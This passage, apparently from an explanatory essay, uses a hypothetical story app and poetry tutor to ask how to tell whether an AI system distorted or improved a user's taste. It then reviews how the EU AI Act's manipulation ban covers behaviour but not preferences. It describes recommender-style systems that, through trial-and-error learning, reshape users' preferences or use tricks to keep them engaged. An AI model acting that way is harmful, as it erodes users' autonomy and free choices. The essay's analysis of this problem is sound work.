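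New readers' ratings would be a useful check on the story app. If new readers rate its filler at 3 and people who have used the app for a month rate the same filler at 9, the app has probably changed its readers' tastes or kept only the readers who liked it. The developer could find out which by assigning readers to the app at random and continuing to survey those who leave. But new readers would also rate the tutor's difficult poems at 3, so a developer who relied on their ratings would shut down the tutor.

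The developer could ask experienced readers who learned to enjoy poetry elsewhere. They might rate the difficult poems at 9 and the filler at 3, which would give the verdicts most people expect. But someone has to choose these readers. Readers who had spent a month with a rival's filler would be just as independent of the story app, and they might rate the app's filler at 9.

### Behaviour and preferences in EU law

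The European Union's AI Act prohibits some kinds of manipulation. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) objected that the draft, with the amendments the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, covered only distortions of people's behaviour. They argued that a system could distort someone's preferences now but affect what that person does only much later, when the law would be hard to apply. They proposed that the Act "expressly prohibit AI systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort" preferences.

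The final Act did not adopt this wording. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, still refers to "materially distorting human behaviour" in ways likely to cause significant harm, especially to health or financial interests. It mentions people's autonomy and free choices as things that manipulation impairs. *Prohibited practices*, published by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the ban applies only when a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, these techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and harm follows or is reasonably likely.

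The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. This matters for systems that learn by trial and error to change people's tastes, because they can do so without anyone intending it.

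The gap is therefore narrower than the 2023 proposal suggests. A new preference usually changes what a person does, and the Act can cover that behaviour if the other conditions hold. But proving the connection years later would be difficult, and the harm must be significant. Irene's story app would almost certainly be legal, even if it used some trick to keep her reading, because a month of bad stories does little harm to her health or finances.

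Adding preferences to the Act would make it easier to intervene before any harmful behaviour followed. It would not settle whether the story app had distorted Irene's taste or the tutor had improved it. To decide that, a court would have to choose a baseline for what her undistorted taste would have been.
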